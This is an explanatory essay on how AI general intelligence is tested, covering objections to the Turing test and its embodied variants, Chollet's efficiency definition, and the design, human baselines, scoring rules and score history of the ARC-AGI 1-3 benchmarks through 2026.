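The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons to doubt that French's questions would work. Turing had the players communicate in writing to hide irrelevant clues, and a tester could likewise hide reaction times. People may also agree on the answers less than French thought. One of the entry's authors considers "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like the slang word "fugly". Finally, a machine that learns could pick up the same associations a child does.

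Later evidence supports that last reply. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and GPT-4.5 passed with ordinary interrogators despite never having lived a human life. This counts against French's prediction, though not decisively, since few interrogators asked anything so strange and those who did were unusually good at spotting machines. French's other point, that the test rewards resemblance to people, still holds.

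Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a similar complaint in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), objecting that the test has no place for intelligence that is weaker than ours, stronger or different. A machine that is much better than people at something has to hide it to pass. Even a person can seem too capable, and Legg and Hutter mention a human player whom a judge took for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A machine that refuses to lie will also fail as soon as someone asks whether it is a machine.

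The best defence of the test is that Turing never said an intelligent machine had to pass. He offered success as a sign of intelligence, and intelligent machines that fail don't undermine that claim. But because they can fail, a failure is weak evidence about intelligence. For example, GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one of 37 interrogators in New Zealand, which is good evidence that it didn't seem human under those conditions, but weak evidence about its intelligence.

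Hayes and Ford also object that when judges find no difference between a machine and a person, they may not have looked hard enough. The Stanford entry answers that the test deliberately uses ordinary judges because they should overlook differences that have nothing to do with intelligence. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators paid more attention to typos and writing style than to knowledge or reasoning, so they often noticed irrelevant differences instead of looking for relevant ones.

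They also complain that the test can detect only complete success. In the man-woman game, they argue, a man would nearly always lose if even one in ten of his remarks didn't sound like a woman's. The Stanford entry points out that this depends on how much he says. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of giving him away, his chance of getting through N answers is 0.9ᴺ, which is 66% for four answers but only 0.5% for fifty. A short game can therefore let through an imitation that a long one would expose, if the interrogator notices the slips.

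### What text leaves out

An interrogator can ask about nearly anything in writing, but an answer in writing is sometimes a poor substitute for the ability itself.

| Ability | What a player can show in text | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Describing where people usually keep salt | Finding the salt in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Movement | Explaining how to tie a knot | Tying it |
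| Learning | Using a new rule a few minutes after hearing it | Getting better at a job over several weeks |
| Acting on the world | Planning a house move | Carrying out the plan when the van doesn't arrive |

Text works much better for knowledge, reasoning and explanation, because giving a good answer is often the ability being tested. A player who writes down a correct mathematical proof, for instance, has done the whole task.

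GPT-5 has already shown this gap in learning. It passed in 15-minute games even though it scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle in almost any job, but a stranger might not notice the problem in 15 minutes.

In *The Annotation Game* (2008), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects to the text-only format because people can do a lot more than exchange emails. Around 1990, he proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to do "everything that real people can do" in the physical world, and people can't tell its behavior from a real person's.

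Nobody has worked out the rules of the Total Turing Test in much detail. McDermott imagines a party where robots and people mingle and the people afterwards rate how human everyone seemed. The robots would have to know that they were pretending, or they might wonder why they never got thirsty. They would also have to lie about it, perhaps by making unnecessary trips to the bathroom. The test therefore has the same problem as Turing's version, that an intelligent machine can fail it, and the problem is arguably worse because a robot can also fail if its skin doesn't seem human.

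Larry Hauser and others have also objected, according to the Stanford entry, that the extra test may be redundant. Harnad thought that a machine probably couldn't converse like a person without a robot's abilities, in which case the written test already checks for them indirectly. Language models have since made this hard to believe, because they passed written tests without bodies, at least in conversations of 5 to 15 minutes.

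In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares artificial animals with living ones. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam as skilfully as a real beaver. They argue that people share most of their abilities to perceive and move with other animals, and that these abilities are a foundation for human intelligence that language tests miss. The machine doesn't have to pretend to be human. But an artificial beaver could pass without being able to count, so the test covers only one part of general intelligence.

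Severely disabled people are intelligent without bodily skill, which is a strong argument against requiring it at all. Block makes the related point that a paralysed person keeps the capacity to act intelligently but lacks the means to exercise it. A test that requires tying knots would wrongly fail many people, so passing it can't be a necessary condition for intelligence.

This argument is convincing for movement but doesn't cover the other gaps, because a paralysed person can usually still see or hear, remember last week and learn a new subject over several months. Someone who accepts it can drop the knot-tying test and still ask a machine to show that it learns. Whether to require physical skill anyway, as household and robot tests do, depends on whether the definition of AGI covers physical work.

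### A pass as evidence

In 1976, the philosopher James Moor proposed treating success in the Turing test as inductive evidence of intelligence. Passing would neither define thinking nor prove it, and later discoveries could overturn the conclusion that a machine is intelligent. Moor's example is discovering that a person had been operating the machine by remote control.

Block's table doesn't undermine this reading, because evidence doesn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative. Shieber points out that Moor's reasoning is an inference to the best explanation. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on what else could explain the pass.

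Several alternative explanations for GPT-4.5's success are easy to dismiss. Luck is very unlikely, since the model won 185 of 254 games with the persona. A table of stored conversations would be far too large, and a hidden human operator would require fraud by the experimenters. The remaining serious rival to general intelligence is that the model was very good at casual conversation but much less capable at some other things people can do. Both explanations predict these wins, so the wins do little to decide between them.

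According to the Stanford entry, a conversation test gives stronger evidence with longer games, more skilled interrogators and human players, and more independent runs. A model that repeatedly convinced experts it was human, while they asked about every subject they could think of, would be hard to dismiss as only good at small talk.

Passing a conversation test would be better evidence for some abilities than for others. In early 2026, a comment in Nature drew on Turing's test to argue that current AI already has general intelligence. The blog post *Turing cycles* replies that human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. A long conversation with an expert could be excellent evidence that a machine can reason and explain, but not show whether it would remember any of the conversation the following week.

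## What do the ARC-AGI puzzles measure?

The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a person or machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He wanted to measure fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Its counterpart is crystallised knowledge, which helps in a history quiz.

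### Why skill isn't enough

Skill at chess, like a good exam result, is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. A person must have learned to play, and could use the same ability to learn many other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can give a machine skill at a known task without giving it that general ability. They can build knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM did with its chess computer Deep Blue, or train a system on so much data that it has already seen something close to every situation it will face.

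OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is one of Chollet's examples of the second way. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting to play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to win.

Chollet objects to treating skill at one task as a sign that a system could cope with tasks nobody prepared it for. He accepts measuring skill when skill at that task is all you want. Someone who needs a chess program, for example, has no reason to care how much training it took.

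### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Of two systems that start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. In simplified form, his formula is

$$I \approx \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left[ \omega_T \, S_T \, \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

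I is the system's intelligence, T is a task, S is the skill the system reaches and ω is how much we value that skill. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that a system might go through. The other terms need more explanation:

- The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. For human-like intelligence, it is the tasks that people can learn.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts on the task. It is the share of a good solution that is already there.
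- E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system receives while learning. If a fast learner needs ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred, the last ninety count only for the slow one.
- G is the generalisation difficulty, the share of a good solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest rule fitting its training examples supplies. At zero, there is nothing new to work out.

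Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true", and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. The simplest rule that fits past examples can therefore fail on new ones.

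Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with G = 0.3. Both start with P = 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. The fraction is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1 for the first and 0.3/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5 for the second, so the second system is half as intelligent as the first on this task.

Nobody can calculate these terms exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of shortest programs, the same incomputable quantity that Legg and Hutter use to define universal intelligence. Unlike them, he thinks a test has to take humans as its standard, because human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

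*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition makes AGI harder to reach just by adding more training data, because it compares how efficiently people and machines use data rather than the highest performance they can reach. Chollet offers it as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition.

### What a puzzle looks like

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to build the output from scratch, including choosing its size. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and there are ten colours.

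Here is an invented example. Each input grid is black except for a coloured rectangle and a single coloured cell.

- In the first pair, the rectangle is red and has two rows and two columns, with a blue cell somewhere below it. The output grid has two rows and two columns and is entirely blue.
- In the second pair, the rectangle is green and has one row and three columns, with a yellow cell below it. The output is a row of three yellow cells.
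- In the third pair, the rectangle is grey and has three rows and two columns, with a red cell below it. The output has three rows and two columns and is entirely red.

The test grid contains a blue rectangle with two rows and four columns, and a green cell above it.

In all three pairs, the output seems to take its size from the rectangle and its colour from the single cell. A solver who first guessed that the output was a copy of the rectangle would get the size right in every pair but the colour wrong. Under the size-and-colour rule, the answer is a grid with two rows and four columns, all green.

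But in all three pairs, the single cell was below the rectangle. The rule could also have been to take the size from the upper shape and the colour from the lower one, which would make the answer a single blue cell. Most people would probably try the green grid first, but the examples don't rule out the other answer.

Solvers get two attempts at each test grid (Chollet originally allowed three). ARC Prize (2025) allows the second attempt because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses, and because the puzzles may contain mistakes. Only an exact match counts, so a solver who got seven of the eight green cells right would score zero.

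### Core knowledge priors

You don't need language or schooling to solve the invented puzzle, but you do need to see a block of red cells as one object. Chollet tried to limit the required knowledge to core knowledge priors, basic notions that humans have very early. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, write that children typically acquire them before the age of four. The list comes from a theory in developmental psychology and has four parts:

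- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact. In a puzzle, a shape might slide until it hits another.
- Some objects are agents with goals. The grids don't move, but a solver may find it helpful to see a line as trying to get around an obstacle.
- Numbers allow counting, comparing, and simple addition and subtraction. The puzzles rarely involve quantities above ten.
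- Basic geometry and topology include symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside.

The puzzles leave out letters, arrows and pictures of real things, because people have to learn what those mean. Leaving them out is meant to make the comparison fair to machines and to people from different cultures. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists haven't settled exactly which priors are innate, and that his puzzles may not capture them correctly.

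### What the score leaves out

The ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of tasks solved, so it directly measures only one term of the formula. Chollet tried to control the other terms through the design of the puzzles.

| Term | How the benchmark treats it |
|---|---|
| Skill | Measures it as the share of tasks solved |
| Scope | Restricts it to grid puzzles that need only core knowledge |
| Priors | Assumes core knowledge but doesn't measure what else a system knows |
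| Experience | Fixes the number of examples in each task but doesn't count earlier training |
| Generalisation difficulty | Makes every task different but doesn't put a number on how new it is |

A child and a language model that both solve a puzzle from three examples get the same score. But the model may have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, in which case the formula would give it a large P and a lower intelligence. ARC Prize's testing policy doesn't limit the computing power or money used to train a model beforehand. In 2019, Chollet wrote that a test of this kind shouldn't be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. It is hard to check whether a large language model's priors stay within that limit, and for most models they probably don't.

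Chollet also conceded that nobody had established the test's validity by checking whether people who do well on it do well at other things.

### Keeping the puzzles secret

Both versions have several sets of tasks, with different levels of secrecy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page and its *ARC-AGI-2* page list these sizes:

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Teaching the format and the priors |
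| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Letting developers test their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Final ranking in the prize competition |

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set because they run on their providers' computers, so it has to send the puzzles there. It requires the providers to agree not to keep the puzzles, and it doesn't give the models web search, which could also leak them, but it accepts that some may leak over time. Competition entries run offline, so the private set they are tested on doesn't carry this risk.

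Scores can leak information about secret tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the competitions from 2020 to 2024 revealed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each score reveals very little about the tasks, but thousands of them could help competitors fit their programs to those 100 puzzles. In the 2025 competition, ARC Prize showed entrants their scores on the semi-private set and used the private set only for the final result.

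### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. It was created partly because some of the original puzzles could be solved by brute-force search, in which a program tries combinations of simple operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, until one fits all the examples. Chollet and colleagues found that entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by this method. They removed those tasks because a program can solve them without understanding them.

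They also designed puzzles that need more rules. If a program has 100 operations to choose from, there are only 100 one-step solutions to try, but 100⁵, or ten billion, five-step ones. Four kinds of puzzle make particular use of this sort of complexity:

- Several rules apply at once. In one task, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes and fits them into holes of the same shape.
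- Each step depends on the one before. For example, the position of each new object depends on where the previous one ended up, so there is no way to skip ahead.
- The context changes the rule. The solver stacks shapes on one side of the grid, but the colour of their outline determines which side.
- The puzzle defines its own symbols. A small rectangle with two holes might show which colour to give every shape with two holes.

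ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also harder for people than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average solving time of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and about 5 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives a lower figure for its puzzles, 2.7 minutes.

### How well do people do?

ARC-AGI-1 had no proper human baseline when it was released. Two people had tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, but both were clearly good at such puzzles, so their scores are weak evidence of how well most people would do. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later tested 1,729 online workers on the public tasks. On the evaluation set, they solved an average of 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one person found the solution within three attempts.

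For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person in San Diego. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task stayed in the pool only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. Chollet and colleagues balanced the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.

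The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is based on the fact that each task was solved by at least two people. It doesn't mean that anyone solved all of them. The average person's score in ARC Prize's launch table is 60%.

The difference matters because a task can meet the two-person rule even if most people can't solve it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the study, says that about nine or ten people tried each task. Suppose that only one person in five can solve a certain task and ten people try it. The probability that at least two succeed is

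$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 62\%$$

So a task that defeats 80% of people would still have a good chance of getting in.

The average human score depends on how the results are grouped and which tasks are included. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. A LessWrong post, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, estimates from a chart in the paper that people averaged 53% or lower on the semi-private tasks, which are used for official machine scores.

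These averages may understate what people can do. The study counted any task that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. According to the LessWrong post, people also had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each solution, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles. With unlimited time and a reason to persist, they would probably have done better.

A machine that scored 80% would therefore be well above the average tester but 20 points below the panel. Both comparisons are fair, as long as nobody presents the panel's 100% as a typical person's score. For ARC-AGI-1, the launch table lists the workers' 64.2% from three attempts beside machine scores from two. The workers' comparable score, from two attempts, is 60.2%.

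Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's scores and their occupation, their programming or mathematical background, or how good they said they were at puzzles. They take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. The finding suggests that specialist knowledge isn't much help, but it can't show what the tasks measure. One might even expect a test of general problem-solving to favour people who are good at puzzles, although self-reports are a crude way to identify them.

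### Cost per task

ARC Prize also began reporting each system's cost per task with ARC-AGI-2. It argues that a brute-force search could solve every puzzle given enough time and money, and that this wouldn't be intelligence. It bases machine costs on the provider's retail prices. It puts the human cost at $17 per task, based on what it paid the testers, but thinks the true cost is more like $2 to $5 because much of the money went on getting people to show up.

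Chollet's formula measures efficiency by how much information a system needs to learn something. Cost per task is a rough measure of a different kind of efficiency, because it mostly reflects how much computing the system does during the test. It leaves out the training data, and it can fall because chips get cheaper, even if the system learns no more efficiently than before.

In 2019, Chollet suggested a format closer to his definition. Solvers would request new examples and get feedback on their answers, and their score would depend on how much feedback they needed before they could reliably answer correctly. ARC-AGI-3 uses part of this idea by making the puzzles interactive and counting the player's actions.

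## How does ARC-AGI-3 test and score an agent?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based puzzle games, which ARC Prize calls environments. It tests agents, which are systems that see the result of each action before choosing the next. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who were also new to the game. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark on 25 March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

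### One level, step by step

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Players know which controls are available, and models get a short prompt that begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The games have codes such as ls20 instead of names because, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, a name might give away the goal.

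*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) shows how one agent began the first level of ls20. The opening screen has a blue and orange square on a tiled floor, a small plus sign, and a black box with a blue shape inside. It also has a larger blue shape, a yellow bar and three red squares, which turn out to be a status display.

ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities, and even this easy level uses all of them. The first is exploration. The agent guessed that the blue and orange square was the player and that the yellow bar showed how many moves were left. It pressed "up" to check the first guess. The square moved up one tile and the bar shrank, which confirmed both guesses.

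The second is modelling, or working out how the game behaves. Stepping on the plus sign changes the larger blue shape, but a player can only be sure of that after trying it. The third is goal-setting. The shape in the box is the same as the larger one except for its size and a quarter turn, which suggests that the player has to make them match and then enter the box. The last is planning a route to the plus sign, which is at least six moves away, and from there to the box before the moves run out.

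Later levels build on this one. In an early version of ls20, the second level added items that refill the moves, the third made colour matter as well as shape, and the eighth showed only part of the map (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*).

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examined how people approach the games by analysing 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people who were asked to think aloud. Only 9% of actions were purely for gathering information, while 47% were aimed at a goal and 28% served both purposes. When players wanted information, they were testing a definite idea about half the time and trying something just to see what would happen 41% of the time.

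Players also drew on what they already knew. One thought an object might be a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. ARC Prize keeps learned symbols out of the games, as it did with the older puzzles, but it can't stop players from remembering other games. Models draw on knowledge of other games too, and one compared a game to peg solitaire. So crystallised knowledge probably still helps both people and machines a little.

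### Why games instead of puzzles?

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives the solver all the examples at once, so it can't test whether the solver would have known what to look for. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, players have to find the information themselves, and every attempt uses up an action.

Counting actions also roughly measures experience, the E in Chollet's formula, which the older puzzles held fixed. A player who needs 20 actions to work out and finish a level has learned from less experience than one who needs 200. ARC Prize calls this measure action efficiency.

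Only moves in the game count toward the score. Banwait's agent spent six turns studying the board before it first pressed a key, and this didn't lower its score. A model can think for as long as its budget allows. As with the older puzzles, the score doesn't account for the model's earlier training.

ARC Prize also made far fewer of the tasks public, so that developers have less to train on. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder than the public ones, and their mechanics are mostly different.

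### What the preview revealed

In July 2025, ARC Prize released three games as a preview and held a competition, judging entries on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It was a small neural network that learned which actions change the screen and then favoured them. ARC Prize classed it as "smart random" because it had no concept of what the game was about.

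Rudakov and colleagues had entered a program that maps every screen it has seen and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. It learns nothing else. After they fixed a bug, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games. They also tried pressing buttons at random. With 4,000 actions per game, this solved six levels of the hidden games, one more than a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had solved in the competition. A difference of one level means little, but clearly a player could finish some levels without understanding them.

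ARC Prize admitted that some of the games were too easy for random search. For the full benchmark, it had programs play at random for up to a million steps, and it set a limit of one random win per 10,000 attempts at a level. First levels can be easier because they serve as tutorials. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

### The scoring rule

The other defence against random search is the score itself, which ARC Prize calls Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that an agent completes, the score is

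$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where h is the human baseline, the number of actions a fairly typical successful player needed, and a is the number of actions the agent took. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* puts the cap inside the square, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

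If the human baseline is 30 actions, an agent's score for the level is:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 15 | 115% (the cap) |
| 27 | 115% (the cap) |
| 30 | 100% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 300 | 1% |

Without the square, the agent that took 60 actions would score 50%, which ARC Prize thought too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The cap means that an agent gets no extra credit for being much better than people, so taking 15 actions scores no higher than taking 27.

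The last row is partly theoretical because ARC Prize, to save money, stops commercial models once they have used five times the human baseline, here 150 actions. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because finishing after that point would earn less than 4% for the level. But a model that is stopped also loses the chance to do better on later levels, which are worth more.

The game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the level number as the weight, so that the tutorial counts least. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. Suppose an agent scores 115% on the first two levels, 100% on the third and 25% on the fourth and fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is

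$$\frac{1 \times 1.15 + 2 \times 1.15 + 3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 0.25 + 6 \times 0}{21} \approx 41\%$$

A second cap prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others. An agent that completes five of the six levels can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the score. In the game vc33, for instance, people need about ten times as many actions for level 6 as for level 1.

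A low score can mean different things. An agent that finishes every level of every game but always takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores 11%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 14% for that game, although it has arguably understood far less than the first agent.

LessWrong user momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that the square penalizes below-human performance "for no reason" and makes the score informative only near human level. ARC Prize did give a reason, and the square does separate a near-human agent from one that wastes half its moves. But momom2 is right that large improvements at the lower end barely change the score.

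### Who set the human baseline?

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It didn't select them for any special skill or tell them that the games had anything to do with AI. They received about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game but could restart a level. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

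ARC Prize included a game in the benchmark only if at least two people, usually out of about ten who tried, finished all its levels. It revised or dropped the other games. This rule is the basis for the human score in the headline of ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026): "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

The results for individual games give a different picture of what one person can do. These are some of the 25 public games:

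| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| wa30 | 14 | 5 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who played r11l finished it, but only one person in seven finished bp35, and in 15 of the games fewer than half the players finished. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

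As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure is for the panel as a whole. A typical person who tries one of these games is more likely to fail than to finish it.

Many of those who failed came close. In bp35, four people finished all but the last of the nine levels, which can be worth up to 80% under the scoring rule. Staff also limited people's time, prompting them to stop after 20 minutes and cutting them off after 30, while Liu and colleagues allowed up to an hour. momom2 estimated from the charts in *ARC-AGI-3*, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, that people would score between 40% and 80% on average. Though rough, this estimate is a more useful comparison for a machine's score than 100%.

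momom2 goes further and calls the headline "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. This seems too harsh. If the aim is to find things that people can do and machines can't, it makes sense to use only games that people can finish. The trouble is that the headline puts two different measures side by side. The humans get 100% because at least two of them finished each game, while the machine loses points for every wasted move.

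### The April 2026 change

The first version of the rule was stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize later made the median player the baseline and raised the cap for each level to 115%. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April, less than three weeks after the launch.

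ARC Prize changed the baseline because luck could affect scores too much. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and an unlucky choice could prevent them from matching the lowest number of actions, however well they played afterwards. When the baseline was the second-best player, one such choice could ruin the score for the level.

The "median player" is the median among those who completed the level, not everyone who tried it. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so when four people complete a level, the third-fastest sets the baseline. When only two or three complete it, the second-best player sets the baseline, as before. The last level of five public games, including bp35, falls into this group, so the change made no difference on some of the hardest levels, where the baseline still comes from the few players who were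 able to finish.

ARC Prize raised the cap because players could easily beat the baseline on nearly every level and still score below 100%. Suppose an agent takes 33 actions on level 2 of a six-level game, where the baseline is 30, and uses far fewer actions than the baseline on the other five levels. Under the old cap it would have scored 98%. Under the new one, its extra points on the other levels make up for level 2, and it scores 100%. ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and machines.

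To score 100% overall, an agent must complete every level, and its weighted average efficiency within each game must at least match the baseline. This is a little looser than ARC Prize's description, which says that 100% now means an AI matched or beat the median human's efficiency on every level of every game. For example, an agent with the maximum score on the first five levels could take 37 actions on the sixth, against a baseline of 30, and still get 100% for the game. The typical participant achieved much less than a perfect total requires, since most attempts at even the easier public games left at least one level unfinished.

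## How have ARC-AGI scores risen since 2019?

AI models have mastered each version of ARC-AGI faster than the one before it. ARC-AGI-1 was released in 2019, and the best models scored 98.5% by June 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's models went from 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the top score rose from under 1% to 99.9% in a little over five months, though ARC Prize changed how it tests models during that time.

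The table lists the main steps. Costs are per task for the first two versions and for a whole test run for ARC-AGI-3.

| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost | Test condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | All contest entries combined | 1 | 49% | — | Private set |
| Late 2024 | Best contest entry | 1 | 55.5% | — | Offline contest |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 1 | 75.7% | Within $10,000 limit | Semi-private set |
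| Dec 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computing | 1 | 87.5% | — | Semi-private set |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 98.5% | — | Semi-private set |
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 2 | 3% | — | Semi-private set |
| Late 2025 | Contest winner | 2 | 24% | $0.20 | Offline contest |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | 45% | $77.16 | Semi-private set |
| Dec 2025 | Poetiq | 2 | 54% | $30.57 | Semi-private set |
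| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 72.1% | $2.74 | Semi-private set |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 2 | 92.5% | — | Semi-private set |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 2 | 95.8% | — | Semi-private set |
| Dec 2026 | Contest winner | 2 | 91.25% | — | Offline contest |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.5% | — | Standard harness |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 1.5% | About $10,000 | Standard harness |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 7.8% | — | Standard harness |
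| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 30.2% | — | Official leaderboard |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.7% | $26,098 | Standard harness |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 99.9% | $18,817 | Provider's harness |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 70.3% | — | Standard harness |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 100% | — | Provider's harness |
| Dec 2026 | Contest winner | 3 | 72.56% | — | Offline contest |

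### ARC-AGI-1: from search to reasoning

Together, the brute-force programs in the 2020 contest solved 49% of the private tasks, so no single entry could have scored higher. Language models did far worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet quoted by the software developer Willison (2024).

In the 2024 contest, the record rose from 33% to 55.5%. The main new method was test-time training. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but test-time training adjusts them again for each puzzle. The system makes many variants of the puzzle's few example pairs by rotating the grids or swapping colours, trains briefly on these, and then attempts the test grid.

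ARC Prize (2024) found it surprising that scores rose at a similar pace on a second leaderboard, where entrants could use commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing. At that point, a good method could apparently make up for a very small computing budget.

The next jump came from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at the lower of two computing levels and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which are meant for that purpose, but the scores come from puzzles that were not public.

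A model that doesn't finish the test can look much better than it is. In April 2025, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o4-mini at its highest effort setting and got answers to only 29 of the 100 semi-private tasks; 89% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize warned people not to report this figure because it expected the score to fall once the model attempted harder tasks. The rule now on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page is to mark missing answers as wrong, which would have given o4-mini a score of about 26%.

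### ARC-AGI-2: refinement loops

Reasoning models' scores fell almost to zero on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 scored 3%. Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the defining theme of the progress that followed in 2025. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, usually a short program, checks it, and uses the errors to write a better one.

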